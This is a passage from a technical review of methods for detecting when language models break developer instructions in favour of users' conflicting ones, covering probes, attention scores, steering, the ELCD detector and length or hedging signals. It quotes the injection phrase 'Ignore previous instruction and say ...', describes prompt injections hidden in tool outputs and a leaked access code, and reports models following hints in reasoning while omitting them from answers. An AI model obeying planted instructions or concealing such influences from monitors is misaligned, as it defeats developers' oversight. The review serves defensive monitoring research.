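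Contributions with the same sign don't show that the model missed the conflict either. Two rules about answer length might both favour "The" as the first word and diverge only fifty words later. The calculation also covers only direct effects through attention. If a later layer combined the two rules and changed the logit, that change would not appear as a contribution from either rule.

Zeng's measure of which rule won can also be wrong when the rules' contributions have a negative sum. It divides each contribution by the sum and counts the rule with the larger share as more influential. If the system's rule contributes −3 and the user's +1, the sum is −2 and the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The system's rule then counts as more influential, although it opposed the chosen token and the user's rule supported it. On this measure, the system's rule had at least an equal share in only 6.52% of system–user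 cases, against 71.01% for the majority's rule in social conflicts. A gap this large probably reflects a real difference, since it matches the models' behaviour, but the exact percentages are hard to interpret.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the attribution in an intervention called V-Steer. V-Steer finds the attention heads where the user's rule contributes more than the system's, then multiplies the information stored there for the system's rule by 3.5 and for the user's by 0.25. In three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the rate of following the system message rose from below 18% to between 70% and 92%.

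This is stronger evidence that the contributions matter, though it is weaker evidence about the choice of heads. Editing all the heads of Llama 3.1 8B worked slightly better than editing only the selected ones, with 83.9% obedience against 83.5% on the simplest prompts. Selecting heads mainly reduced the share of answers that collapsed into repetition, from 0.29% to 0.02%.

Zeng and colleagues also tested cases where the two messages agreed, which the earlier study lacked. In these cases, V-Steer changed Llama's average score by only 2 points, but it lowered the two safety-defence scores by 8.6 and 7.5 points. They measured whether the intervention was harmless but did not check whether the attributions looked different without a conflict, so the claim of conflict detection remains untested.

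### A direction for following instructions

A probe might work better if it predicted something more general than which instruction wins a conflict. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in the hidden states that predicts whether a model will follow an instruction when nothing conflicts with it. Their probe read the hidden state at the last prompt token and had ROC areas of 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks it had not seen in training, as long as its training had included the same types of instruction.

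On new types of instruction, the areas under the curve fell to between about 0.50 and 0.56. Increasing the number of training types to 23 still left performance at chance on unseen types. If the model had a general internal signal of success in following instructions, a probe trained on bullet-point and keyword instructions should have predicted compliance with, say, a word limit better than chance.

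Heo and colleagues also found that a hidden state's position along the direction was more closely linked to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the instruction or the model's familiarity with the task. Rephrasing a request may therefore change the probe's score and the model's compliance together. Steering along the direction improved compliance slightly. A developer could use the probe to compare two wordings of a JSON rule before release, but it is much less useful for a new rule it wasn't trained on.

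The poor transfer resembles what Balp-Straffon and colleagues found between categories of conflict. In both cases, probes learned signals tied to the rules in their training data. An operator with a single product and a fixed system message might accept this, because the travel company needs to protect only a handful of rules and could train a probe for each. A general-purpose monitor would have to cover rules that its builders have not yet seen. (Training data that differs from live traffic causes further problems, which belong with the other confounds.)

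### Values, reasoning and long conversations

Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings on formatting and style may not extend to conflicts over meaning or safety. Jalal-Kamali's *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports the closest later test, which uses requests that conflict mildly with the values a model has learned in training, such as a message with an unkind premise. Llama 3.3 70B asked a clarifying question in response to 42 of 100 such requests and mostly wrote what the user wanted for the other 58. A panel of models labelled the responses.

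A probe at the last prompt token predicted which kind of response would follow, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. Jalal-Kamali also trained an identical probe on Llama 3.2 1B, which read the same prompts but did not produce the responses. That probe reached 0.72, presumably because some prompts were visibly more ambiguous than others.

This control would suit instruction conflicts well because the small model's hidden states can reflect the exact rule in each message and the wording around it, including combinations that the metadata baseline leaves out. If a probe on the answering model outperformed one on the small model, that would be better evidence that it detects something specific to the answering model, though it may also do better just because a larger model represents the same prompt in more detail.

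Jalal-Kamali then steered the 70B model with the simple difference of averages. On 50 requests kept out of the calculation, the share of clarifying questions rose from 40% to 86%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. Removing the direction from every layer cut clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on one half of the requests and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Jalal-Kamali also tried a direction fitted by regularised regression. On average, it separated the responses no better than the difference of averages, and it changed much more between the two halves of the data. The difference of averages may thus be a poor classifier but a good guide to what the model uses, at least for this behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not test steering with it.

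These results show that a probe can predict how a larger model will respond to a conflict over meaning. Because none of the requests involved a system message, the results don't show that a probe can predict whether the model will follow a developer's instruction or a user's. The two studies that did predict this probed models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the work on the leading commercial models because they don't have access to the hidden states.

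Reasoning models are likely to be harder to probe at the last prompt token, because their reasoning comes after it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes at that position to predict whether a model will solve a task. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned at high effort, a linear probe had a ROC area of only 0.64, while a small neural network using the same hidden states reached 0.76. The hidden states therefore still held some information that the linear probe could no longer extract. If conflicts behave in the same way, a low score from a linear probe would not prove that the outcome was still undecided.

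Balp-Straffon and colleagues and Zeng placed each conflict in a single exchange, so neither study covers cases like the English-only rule that Gemma 4 stopped following in Kariyappa and Suh's longer conversations. In such cases, the hidden state at the last prompt token may contain too little trace of the rule for a probe to detect the conflict. Researchers could test this by training one probe on short conversations and another on long ones, then comparing both with a probe applied after a separate question about the conflict. Gemma 4 was able to identify the conflict when asked such a question.

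## Attention and hidden states read during and after the answer

A monitor that also reads the answer can check for a violation directly, whereas a probe at the last prompt token can only predict what the model will do. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) examines prompt injections, in which an attacker plants an instruction in text that the model is supposed to treat as data. On some prompts, repeated sampling produced a mix of answers, of which 57% resisted the planted instruction and the rest followed it. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same in every run of the same prompt, so a probe there would give all the runs the same score and could not tell which ones would follow the planted instruction.

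Monitoring the answer also catches realisation failures, such as the leaked access code in Kariyappa and Suh's example. A monitor that stopped at the end of the reasoning trace would have missed the leak.

The drawback of checking the finished answer is that the operator has to hold it back until the check finishes. A chat product that shows text as the model writes it will already have shown the user the access code by then. The travel company loses little by waiting, since its booking software can't use half a JSON object. An agent that calls tools would have to wait for the check before each call, because a refund or an email may be impossible to undo.

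### Attention to the original instruction

An attention head's weights at any position add up to 1 over the tokens so far, so more attention to one part of the conversation means less for the rest. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, observed that prompt injections moved the attention of certain heads from the original instruction to the planted one. They called this the distraction effect and turned it into a focus score:

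*FS* = (1/|*S*|) Σₕ Σₜ *a*ₕₜ

Here *h* runs over a selected set *S* of heads, *t* runs over the tokens of the original instruction, and *a*ₕₜ is the attention from the last token of the prompt to token *t* in head *h*. A low score triggers an alert. The score is available before the answer begins, and an operator could recompute it at every token of the answer, but the published experiments use only this initial score.

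To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues paired an instruction to say a random word with 30 ordinary sentences, then added "Ignore previous instruction and say ..." to each sentence. They kept a head if its average attention to the instruction on the clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, was above its average on the attacked sentences plus four standard deviations. On Llama 3 8B, this left roughly three heads, about 0.3% of the total. Using only these heads gave a ROC area of 0.986 on the deepset collection of injections, compared with 0.821 for all heads. Across five models, the areas on two datasets were between 0.97 and 1.00.

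The method works less well on longer inputs. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested it on the same five models. The average area under the curve was similarly high on deepset, at 0.97, but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, where an agent meets injections inside long tool outputs such as bank records. Hung and colleagues had reported that longer data barely lowered the focus score, but on the much longer AgentDojo inputs the scores of clean and attacked examples largely overlapped.

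Choosing the heads on AgentDojo examples raised the average only to 0.62. The selection rule is based on the assumption that an attack always draws attention away from the original instruction, but on Qwen2 1.5B, the instruction's share of attention rose in about 42% of heads when AgentDojo inputs contained an attack. A classifier that could weight every head in either direction reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, but no more than 0.65 after training on other data. These figures are rough because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo examples.

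Even a reliable injection detector might not detect instruction conflicts. In these tests, the suspect text was data, which should contain no instructions, but a user's message is supposed to contain them. A compatible request, such as listing the trains by departure time, may draw as much attention away from the JSON rule as a conflicting request for prose. Zeng and colleagues show one real conflict between system and user, but no compatible request for comparison. In their example, the model began a French answer with "Je" and its attention was concentrated on the user's rule, especially in later layers. *HIPO* (2026) measures the shares of attention on the system and user messages at the start of the reply, which is closer to what a conflict monitor needs, but notes that attention weights are not strict proof of causation.

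To copy the leaked access code into its answer, the model presumably had to attend to the system message, where the code was written. A monitor that treated attention to the developer's text as a sign of obedience could therefore have rated the model most obedient at the moment it broke the rule. An attention weight measures how much a head takes from a token, but not whether the model uses that information to follow the rule or break it.

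### Attention entropy

Instead of asking where attention goes, a monitor can measure how widely it spreads. Attention entropy applies the entropy formula to attention weights:

*H* = −(Σⱼ *a*ⱼ log *a*ⱼ) / log *N*

where *a*ⱼ is the attention on token *j* and *N* is the number of tokens available. Dividing by log *N* puts the result between 0, when all the attention is on one token, and 1, when it is spread evenly.

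Attention entropy differs from output entropy, which measures the spread of probability over possible next tokens. Suppose the travel assistant is equally likely to begin with a brace or "There", while its attention is divided equally between the words "JSON" and "prose" in a 1,000-token conversation. Output entropy is 0.69 nats, but attention entropy is 0.10. At the end of the JSON object, the closing brace is nearly certain, so output entropy is close to zero, but attention may be spread over the whole object, which would make attention entropy higher.

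*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) compared output entropy with attention entropy over 97,995 tokens of model responses in a study of mathematical reasoning, and found a correlation of −0.19. Whether a token is easy or hard to predict, it can depend on few or many earlier words. Poor results for output entropy therefore do not rule out attention entropy as a way to detect instruction conflicts, but they also give no reason to expect it to work.

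Evidence from jailbreaks suggests that a simple threshold on attention entropy may not work well. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked attention entropy while three models answered harmful and harmless prompts. The raw changes were small, and entropy also fluctuated on harmless prompts.

### Hidden states and overwritten instructions

Attention weights show which tokens a head draws on, whereas hidden states contain the result of the computation. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, studies overwrites, which are injections that make the model carry out a planted instruction instead of its original task. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer and found a representation that distinguishes doing the original task from doing the planted one. They report that the signal generalises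 across models, wordings of the injection, planted tasks and existing benchmarks, including parts of IH-Bench. The abstract gives no probe accuracies or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how well the signal generalises.

The target is well chosen, because detecting an injection is different from predicting whether the model will follow it. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, a probe separated injected from clean inputs with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. Whether the model followed the injection depended on later processing, so detecting it in early layers is a poor guide to the outcome. On the prompts that could go either way, replacing the hidden state at layer 24 with the average state from resistant cases raised the probability of resisting from 0.57 to 0.93.

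Testing every layer also creates a risk of picking the best one after seeing the results. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports scores for all layers on held-out data, and notes that the highest score does not come from a layer chosen in advance. The best layer was very early in Qwen3.5 9B and somewhat later in Qwen3.5 27B. An operator would need a separate set of labelled examples to choose the layer for each model.

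The overwrite study also turned its signal into a steering vector, which made models keep to the original instruction more often and significantly reduced successful overwrites. This would be good evidence that the models use the signal if other vectors did not have the same effect. In *Who is In Charge?*, steering along random directions also raised compliance, so the experiment needs a random vector of the same size as a control.

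### How ELCD scores a finished answer

The most direct test on conflicts between system and user messages comes from Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*. Their detector, ELCD, looks for what they call response drift, an answer that breaks the developer's rule when the user's instruction conflicts with it. It works in four steps:

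1. The model finishes its answer, and the software collects the final-layer hidden state at every token of that answer.
2. It joins the state at the last token to the average over all the answer's tokens. For Llama 2 7B, this makes a list of 8,192 numbers.
3. A small neural network reduces the list to 256, 128, 64 and finally two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂.
4. The software computes the energy, *E* = −log(exp *z*₁ + exp *z*₂), and flags the answer if the energy is above a threshold.

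For example, outputs of 3 and 1 give an energy of −3.1, while outputs of −1 and 0 give −0.3. In training, compliant answers mostly scored between −6 and −3 and violations between −2 and 2, with a boundary near −2.5.

Only the small network learns, and the language model stays fixed. Training takes a compliant answer and a violation at a time and applies a ranking loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + *E*(compliant) − *E*(violation))

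If the compliant answer scores −4 and the violation −3.5, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the two scores apart. Once the violation scores at least 1 higher than the compliant answer, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training.

ELCD's energy score is the output of a trained classifier, not a measure of the language model's own uncertainty. Ma and colleagues describe low energy as a region of high probability, but the formula doesn't use the model's next-token probabilities, and the training never fits a probability distribution to the hidden states. Swapping the labels and retraining would give low energies to the hidden states that now receive high ones. Ma and colleagues did not compare ELCD with an ordinary classifier on the same hidden states, so their results don't show whether the energy formula or the ranking loss contributes anything.

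Combining the two kinds of hidden state helped. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, either kind alone gave an FPR95 between 27% and 34%, and the two together gave 6.45%. On Llama 2 7B, FPR95 fell less, from about 19% to 15.7%.

### Familiar and unseen conflicts

The training data covers eight pairs of rules, about language, digits, JSON, lists, quotation marks, sentence count, word count and capital letters. Each pair appears in both directions. For example, the developer wants JSON and the user wants prose in some prompts, and the reverse in others. There are 3,200 prompts, half of them with a conflict. Ma and colleagues trained on 70% of the data and kept 20% to test familiar conflicts. To test unseen conflicts, they used three tasks from IHEval: detecting a language, translating and extracting verbs.

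The table gives FPR95, and its baseline columns show the lowest rate among five other detectors.

| Model | ELCD, familiar (%) | ELCD, unseen (%) | Best baseline, familiar (%) | Best baseline, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.70 | 18.10 | 87.20 | 73.79 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.11 | 45.00 | 90.04 | 71.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.67 | 16.59 | 90.54 | 74.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.45 | 12.89 | 92.39 | 90.85 |
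| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.27 | 10.27 | 56.14 | 30.31 |

ELCD does far better than the baselines and keeps much of its accuracy on tasks it was not trained on. Still, an FPR95 of 16.59% means it wrongly flags about one acceptable answer in six, and on Phi-3 it flags nearly half. FPR95 is also computed with a new threshold for each test, so an operator who chose a threshold on familiar rules could not count on catching 95% of violations of a new one.

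The precision-recall areas look better, at 99.1% or more on familiar conflicts for all five models, but some don't fit the other figures. Phi-3's FPR95 of 35.11% limits its area to about 98.7% if half the answers in the test set are violations. Its reported area is 99.46%, which would require about three quarters of the answers to be violations. According to the description of the data, at most half can be, because a violation requires a conflict. Either the test set differed from that description or one of the numbers is wrong.

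Raising the margin in the ranking loss from 1 to 1.2 lowered Llama 2's area under the precision-recall curve from 99.67% to 88.62%. The figures for a margin of 1 are identical to the main test results, which suggests that Ma and colleagues compared margins on the test set. If they also used the test set to choose the margin, their results on familiar conflicts are somewhat optimistic.

### What the network could be detecting

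All five baselines were built to detect attacks. Two are classifiers trained to recognise injections in the prompt, one prompts a language model with a fixed safety question, one checks how strongly the model still favours a known answer to a test instruction, and the last is Attention Tracker. A user's request for prose is not an attack, so a high error rate is unsurprising. The comparison includes no entropy score and no classifier trained on the text of the answer. A language model prompted to check its draft against the developer's rule would also have been a closer comparison.

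The rule pairs appear in both directions, so the answer alone does not determine the label. A French answer, for example, is correct under one system message and a violation under another. But a text classifier that received both the system message and the answer could learn to compare them, and would be a strong baseline. Without that baseline, the results don't show that the hidden states contain anything useful beyond the text.

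The negatives are also easy in one respect, because in prompts without a conflict the field for the user's instruction is empty and only the task remains. Hidden states in the answer depend on the whole conversation, so the network could do well just by detecting that the user had added a rule, regardless of how the model responded. Ma and colleagues give no separate result for conflicts in which the model obeyed the developer, which would help test this. A compatible request, such as listing trains by departure time, would be another useful test, although their formal definition would count even that as a conflict because it covers any user constraint absent from the system message.

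One of the eight pairs, "exactly 10 sentences" and "at least five sentences", is not a conflict, because a ten-sentence answer satisfies both. If the developer requires exactly ten and the model writes seven, it has failed to follow an instruction that nothing contradicted, but its answer is labeled a hierarchy violation.

Two comparisons would separate these possibilities. A researcher could first score a JSON answer and a prose answer to the same conversation. If the network detects violations, the scores should differ. The researcher could then keep the prose answer but replace the user's demand for prose with a request compatible with the developer's rule. The answer still breaks that rule, so a large fall in the score would show that the network was responding to the user's demand.

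### When the hidden states would be worth reading

Ma and colleagues labelled the answers with code that checks whether each one obeys the developer's rule, and manually audited a random sample of the labels. They stress that ELCD cannot use this code at runtime, but the travel company can, because it wrote the JSON rule and a standard parser will show whether an answer obeys it. This check needs no training data or access to hidden states. Code can also check word limits, banned words and most of the other rules in the experiment.

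A hidden-state detector would be more useful for rules that code can't check. A developer might forbid the assistant to give legal advice or hint at unreleased products, and a violation could be worded in many ways. People or another model would have to label the training examples, which would be slower and less reliable than checking with code. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not extend to complex policies about meaning, or to conversations with several turns, where models are more likely to lose track of the developer's rule.

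A company that hosts thousands of products might also want one detector that works on rules the detector has never seen. For that use, the results on unseen conflicts matter most, and other work gives reason for caution. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier to detect injections from the hidden state at the last input token. Its average ROC area was between 0.87 and 0.99 on the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.58 across the others. ELCD reads the answer as well as the prompt, which may explain why it transfers better, but the two studies also differ in their data and targets.

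The detector could also help explain format failures that code has already found. If an answer doesn't parse as JSON, the parser can't show whether the user's message led the model to drop the required format or the model dropped it on its own. The first case calls for stronger protection of the developer's rule, while the second may only need a clearer prompt. To distinguish them, a detector would have to be trained on broken answers of both kinds, including examples where the user's request was compatible with the format.

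## Answer length and expressed hesitation

A monitor that can't read a model's hidden states or probabilities can still count the tokens in the final answer, count the tokens in the reasoning before it, and search the text for words that flag a conflict or hedge. These are three different signals, though they are easy to confuse.

A model might respond to conflicting instructions with an unusually long answer that tries to satisfy both, such as a paragraph with a JSON object underneath, or with a short refusal. Its reasoning should also be longer than for a simple request. The answer might mention the conflict, for example with "You asked for prose, but I can only reply in JSON". All three signals depend on the model detecting the conflict. If it fails at the identification stage described by Kariyappa and Suh, it has no conflict to reason about or mention.

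### The length of the final answer

Answer length depends mostly on the instructions. In the first five rows of the table, the travel assistant lists the same three trains. The token counts are illustrative.

| Developer's rule | User's request | Answer | Tokens (illustrative) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON only | Prose | JSON object | 90 | Obeys |
| JSON only | Prose | Paragraph | 45 | Violation |
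| Prose only | JSON | Paragraph | 45 | Obeys |
| Prose only | JSON | JSON object | 90 | Violation |
| JSON only | Trains by departure time | JSON object | 90 | Obeys, no conflict |
| Travel questions only | Tax advice | Refusal | 20 | Obeys |
| Travel questions only | Tax advice | Full answer | 250 | Violation |

An alarm on answers shorter than 60 tokens would catch every violation for the product that requires JSON, but for the product that requires prose it would go off on every correct answer and miss every violation. With equal numbers from the two products, correct answers and violations both average 67.5 tokens, and the ROC area is 0.5. Length doesn't indicate a conflict either, since the JSON object has 90 tokens whether the user asked for prose or for trains by departure time.

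The problem is worse when the disputed rule is itself about length. One pair used by Geng and colleagues sets "at least 300 words" against "less than 50 words". A threshold of 150 words would show almost perfectly which rule the model had followed, but only because it approximates the code that checks the rule. Language has a similar effect, because most tokenisers split French into more tokens than the equivalent English. A study that mixed such pairs could find a strong link between length and violations solely because of which rules were in the system message.

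A wrong length is also weak evidence of a conflict because models are bad at following length rules in general. Of the six kinds of constraint in *ConInstruct*, models satisfied length constraints least often, even when no other instruction contradicted them.

Short refusals also make answer length harder to interpret. The model obeys the developer when it refuses to give tax advice, but a refusal to write ransomware would be just as short without any conflict between developer and user.

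An operator could instead compare each answer with the usual length for that product. If JSON answers usually run to 90 tokens, a 45-token reply would stand out, and so would a mixed reply of 135 tokens. But a JSON parser would catch both more reliably. For a rule that code can't check, such as a ban on legal advice, there is no obvious reason for violations to be consistently longer or shorter than correct answers.

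### How often models mention a conflict

The largest count of how often models mention a conflict comes from WhoWins, the benchmark that Laddha and colleagues used to test position, role and label. Each scenario has a task and up to five instructions, of which a reply can satisfy at most one. The model must choose a tool, where to write a file, an output format or the order of three steps, or decide whether to carry out a restricted action. The instructions come from an operator's policy, a repository's configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. The policy and configuration file are both in the system message.

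In one scenario, each of the five sources contains an instruction to write the reply's field names in a different style, such as camelCase or snake_case. Qwen3 8B followed the instruction in the tool result. Code scored all 1,887,356 replies, and the Qwen models ran both with and without reasoning.

The table gives the range across model sizes and reasoning settings. The percentages cover only "decided" replies, in which the model chose an option that one of the sources had asked for.

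| Share of decided replies (%) | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two instructions wins, both in one message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| First of the same two wins, in separate messages | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |
| System message's instruction wins against a later one | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |
| Reply to a two-way conflict flags it or hedges | 0.14–1.38 | 0.22–1.69 | 2.14–2.92 |

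Position could therefore favor either the earlier or the later instruction, depending on whether the two shared a message. On Qwen 3, the operator's instruction won 20 to 48 percentage points more often when it came after the competing one than when it came before. Contrary to the first row, *ConInstruct* found that models were more likely to follow the later constraint in a single message. Its instructions average 139 words, while most of those in WhoWins are a single line, and the models also differ. An operator would have to test the particular model and layout to know which instruction a reply probably followed when it doesn't mention the conflict.

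The models almost never mentioned the instruction they didn't follow, whichever one it was. gpt-oss-120b did so most often, at a rate of 2.92%. Qwen3.5 27B gave one of the few replies that mentioned the conflict. Given five instructions about which tool to use, it began "Based on the conflicting instructions provided", listed all five, and followed the user's over the operator's.

### What the keyword count leaves out

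Laddha and colleagues found these mentions with fixed keyword patterns, which mark each answer as flagging the conflict, hedging or silent. Such patterns can miss paraphrases like "I went with your most recent setting", which implies that an earlier setting existed but contains no word for conflict. They can also match unrelated text, particularly in software tasks, where a "merge conflict" has nothing to do with instructions. The patterns cover only the answer text, not the reasoning, and a model that calls a tool without writing much text has little room to mention a conflict.

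The restriction to decided replies probably matters more. A model that stops and asks which instruction to follow has not chosen an option, so its reply is excluded from the calculation. The gpt-oss models took no action in 18% to 23% of usable replies. Laddha and colleagues report that most of these replies asked for missing content, such as a file the task mentioned, but not how many asked about the conflict. The 2.92% is therefore an upper limit only for replies that chose an option.

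Some models often raise a conflict by asking the user for clarification. In *ConInstruct*, where both constraints are in the user's message, Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user in 45% of cases with one or two conflicts. It asked for clarification in 36% of cases and openly resolved the conflict in the other 9%. GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases. A language model classified these replies, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 400.

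Models also acknowledged conflicts more often when an instruction contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of replies when there were one or two conflicts and in 64% when there were five or six. The lower rate is probably more relevant in practice, because a real disagreement between a developer and a user is more likely to involve one rule than six.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned only 2.7% of the conflicts between system and user messages in the tests by Geng and colleagues. The rules and scoring differ, but there is also a plausible reason not to mention these conflicts. Only the user can resolve a contradiction in their own instructions, whereas the hierarchy already resolves one between the user and the developer, and explaining the choice could reveal instructions that the developer wants to keep private. The travel company might prefer a JSON object with no comment. Silence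 may be correct in such a case, and it doesn't show that the model missed the conflict or chose wrongly.

### Flags as an alarm

Rare flags could still be useful if models almost never raised them without a conflict. *ConInstruct* gives some evidence on this. It also tested four models on 100 instructions without conflicts, and none asked for unnecessary clarification. It then added a prompt telling the models to look for conflicts and ask about them.

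| Model | Conflicts mentioned, no added prompt (%) | Conflicts queried, with the prompt (%) | False alarms, with the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 96 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 96 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 82 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 | 84 | 22 |

If 100 of 10,000 requests contained a conflict, GPT-4o with the added prompt would catch 96 of them and raise 3,960 false alarms, so about one alarm in 42 would be real. Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the prompt would mention 18 of the conflicts. It raised no false alarms in 100 instructions, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean nearly 300 false alarms in this example. It would take a test on several thousand ordinary requests to show whether an unprompted flag is a precise signal.

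As in the tests by Geng and colleagues, a flag was a poor guide to which instruction the model had followed. In WhoWins, Qwen 3 followed the earlier of two conflicting instructions in 33% of the replies that flagged or hedged and in 13% of those that did neither. For Qwen 3.5, the figures were 44% and 28%. Both models were somewhat more likely to follow the earlier instruction, which was often but not always the operator's, when they flagged or hedged. But Qwen 3 still followed the later one in two thirds of those replies.

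Hedged answers can also be less balanced than they look. In *Silent Arbitration*, a language model placed each answer on a five-point scale between the two opposing personas. Of the answers that looked like compromises, 35% leaned to one side. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer.

Prompts that presented the two personas separately ("As a buyer... As a seller...") also led to more answers with a separate part for each persona, while prompts that blended their traits led to more one-sided answers. These changes were nearly nine times as large as those from ordinary paraphrasing. Rewriting a system message could therefore change how visibly the model hedges without adding or removing any conflict.

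### Hesitation in the reasoning

A reasoning trace may contain information that the answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a claim that a leaked answer key lists B as the correct answer. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

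On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, and then answered with the single letter C. A monitor that read only the answer would have found no sign of hesitation.

Part of this gap may be another effect of length. Young searched for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "professor". A trace of more than 4,000 tokens offers many chances for one of them to appear, sometimes for unrelated reasons, while a one-letter answer offers none. The study also concerns false hints, not rival instructions. Still, it gives a good reason to search the reasoning as well as the answer for mentions of a conflict, where the operator can see it. (Some commercial services hide the reasoning text.)

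General hesitation words are much less useful than explicit mentions of the conflict. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted words such as "wait" and "but" in 6,023 responses from reasoning models and found an average of 106 per response. "Wait" appeared more than once in 96% of them. Largely the same words mark high-entropy points in ordinary mathematical reasoning, so a monitor that flagged "wait" would flag almost every request. It would have to look instead for a sentence that names both instructions and states that they clash.

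### The length of the reasoning

If the reasoning is hidden, the operator may still see how many tokens it used. The best reason to expect a conflict to raise this number is that reasoning models tend to overthink questions with a missing premise. The analogy is imperfect because such a question may have no good answer, whereas a model given conflicting instructions can easily follow either one, for example by writing JSON or prose.

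No published study appears to have compared reasoning length on prompts with and without a conflict between system and user. Laddha and colleagues stored the reasoning from WhoWins but did not analyse it. Their data would suit the comparison well because they also gave each model every instruction on its own in the same layout. They do report the share of replies that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. In conflicts, turning reasoning on raised that share at all seven Qwen 3.5 sizes, by up to 8 percentage points, but barely changed it on Qwen 3. Without the same figures for instructions given on their own, it's impossible to tell whether the conflicts caused the increase.

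Reasoning did not consistently help models obey the operator either. It raised the operator's share of wins by up to 13 points at four of the five Qwen 3 sizes, but lowered it by up to 13 points at five of the seven Qwen 3.5 sizes. It helped more when the prompt gave each instruction a numerical priority. Qwen3.5 122B then followed the higher-priority instruction in 95% of decided replies, up from 76%. Flags in the final answer became slightly more common on every Qwen 3 model and less common on most Qwen 3.5 models. The runs with and without reasoning also used different sampling temperatures, so reasoning alone may not explain these differences. The results don't support treating a long trace as a sign that the model resolved a conflict correctly.

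Young made the closest direct measurement of length, comparing cases where both the reasoning and the answer mentioned the hint with cases where only the reasoning did. The median traces were 4,832 and 4,276 tokens long, respectively. The rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group tends to have longer traces, was 0.064. This corresponds to a ROC area of about 0.53, so length barely distinguished the groups.

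The published test statistic doesn't match this figure. It would give a correlation of about 0.28 if the test used all 9,222 cases in the two groups, so either the test used fewer cases or one of the numbers is wrong. A separate comparison within each model also found no significant difference, which makes the smaller figure more believable. Every prompt in this comparison contained a hint that the model followed, so the result can help show whether length reveals an undisclosed influence, but not whether that influence made the reasoning longer.

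Length also varies greatly for other reasons. On the computer-use tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026), the number of reasoning tokens per attempt varied 16-fold across ten models, so a threshold would have to be set for each model. Even within one model, a problem's difficulty doesn't reliably predict length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that trace length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data instead of how complex it is. It also cites work in which reasoning grew with complexity up to a point and then shrank, although the model had tokens left.

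Irrelevant text in the prompt can shorten a model's reasoning considerably. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, and after an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation. In the most extreme case, an earlier problem cut Gemini 3 Flash's average reasoning on science questions by 74%, from 12,927 tokens to 3,334. On mathematics problems, the Shakespeare passage cut Qwen3.5 27B's reasoning by 53%. With reasoning off, it cut the model's answers by 19%. Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened the model's reasoning by 18%. If an instruction conflict made the travel assistant reason for 20% longer, a slightly longer conversation could hide the whole effect.

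Hesitation words also became rarer. Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning traces and had the model regenerate them with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. With no irrelevant text, "but" appeared in 46% of the regenerated endings and "maybe" in 23%. With about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, those figures fell to 20% and 9%, and the model was twice as likely to finish its reasoning within the 64 tokens. If ordinary conversation has the same effect, answer length and expressed hesitation would both become weaker signals as a conversation grows, while models become more likely to lose track of the developer's rule.

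## Confounds and gaming

All of these signals respond to things other than conflict. Irrelevant text shortens a model's reasoning, an instruction to answer in JSON lengthens its answer, and a high temperature raises its entropy, whether or not the developer and the user disagree. Users and training can also change a signal so that it no longer tracks conflicts.

The paper *monitoring monitorability* argues that a signal can be useful if it helps identify some aspect of what the model does, even if it doesn't faithfully record the model's computation. By that standard, a confound is harmless as long as it stays correlated with the target. For example, if travellers who object to JSON happened to write long messages, the travel company could detect conflicts from message length alone. This would stop working if a redesigned app made everyone's messages shorter.

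### What moves each signal without a conflict

In the table, "measured" means a study described earlier tested the effect, even if the effect was small. "Partly" means the test used a related signal or changed something else at the same time. "Built in" means the effect follows from how a monitor computes the signal. "Expected" means the evidence is indirect, though researchers may have tested some of these effects elsewhere.

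| Confound | Output entropy | Refusal mass | Probe | Attention | Answer or reasoning length | Expressed hesitation |
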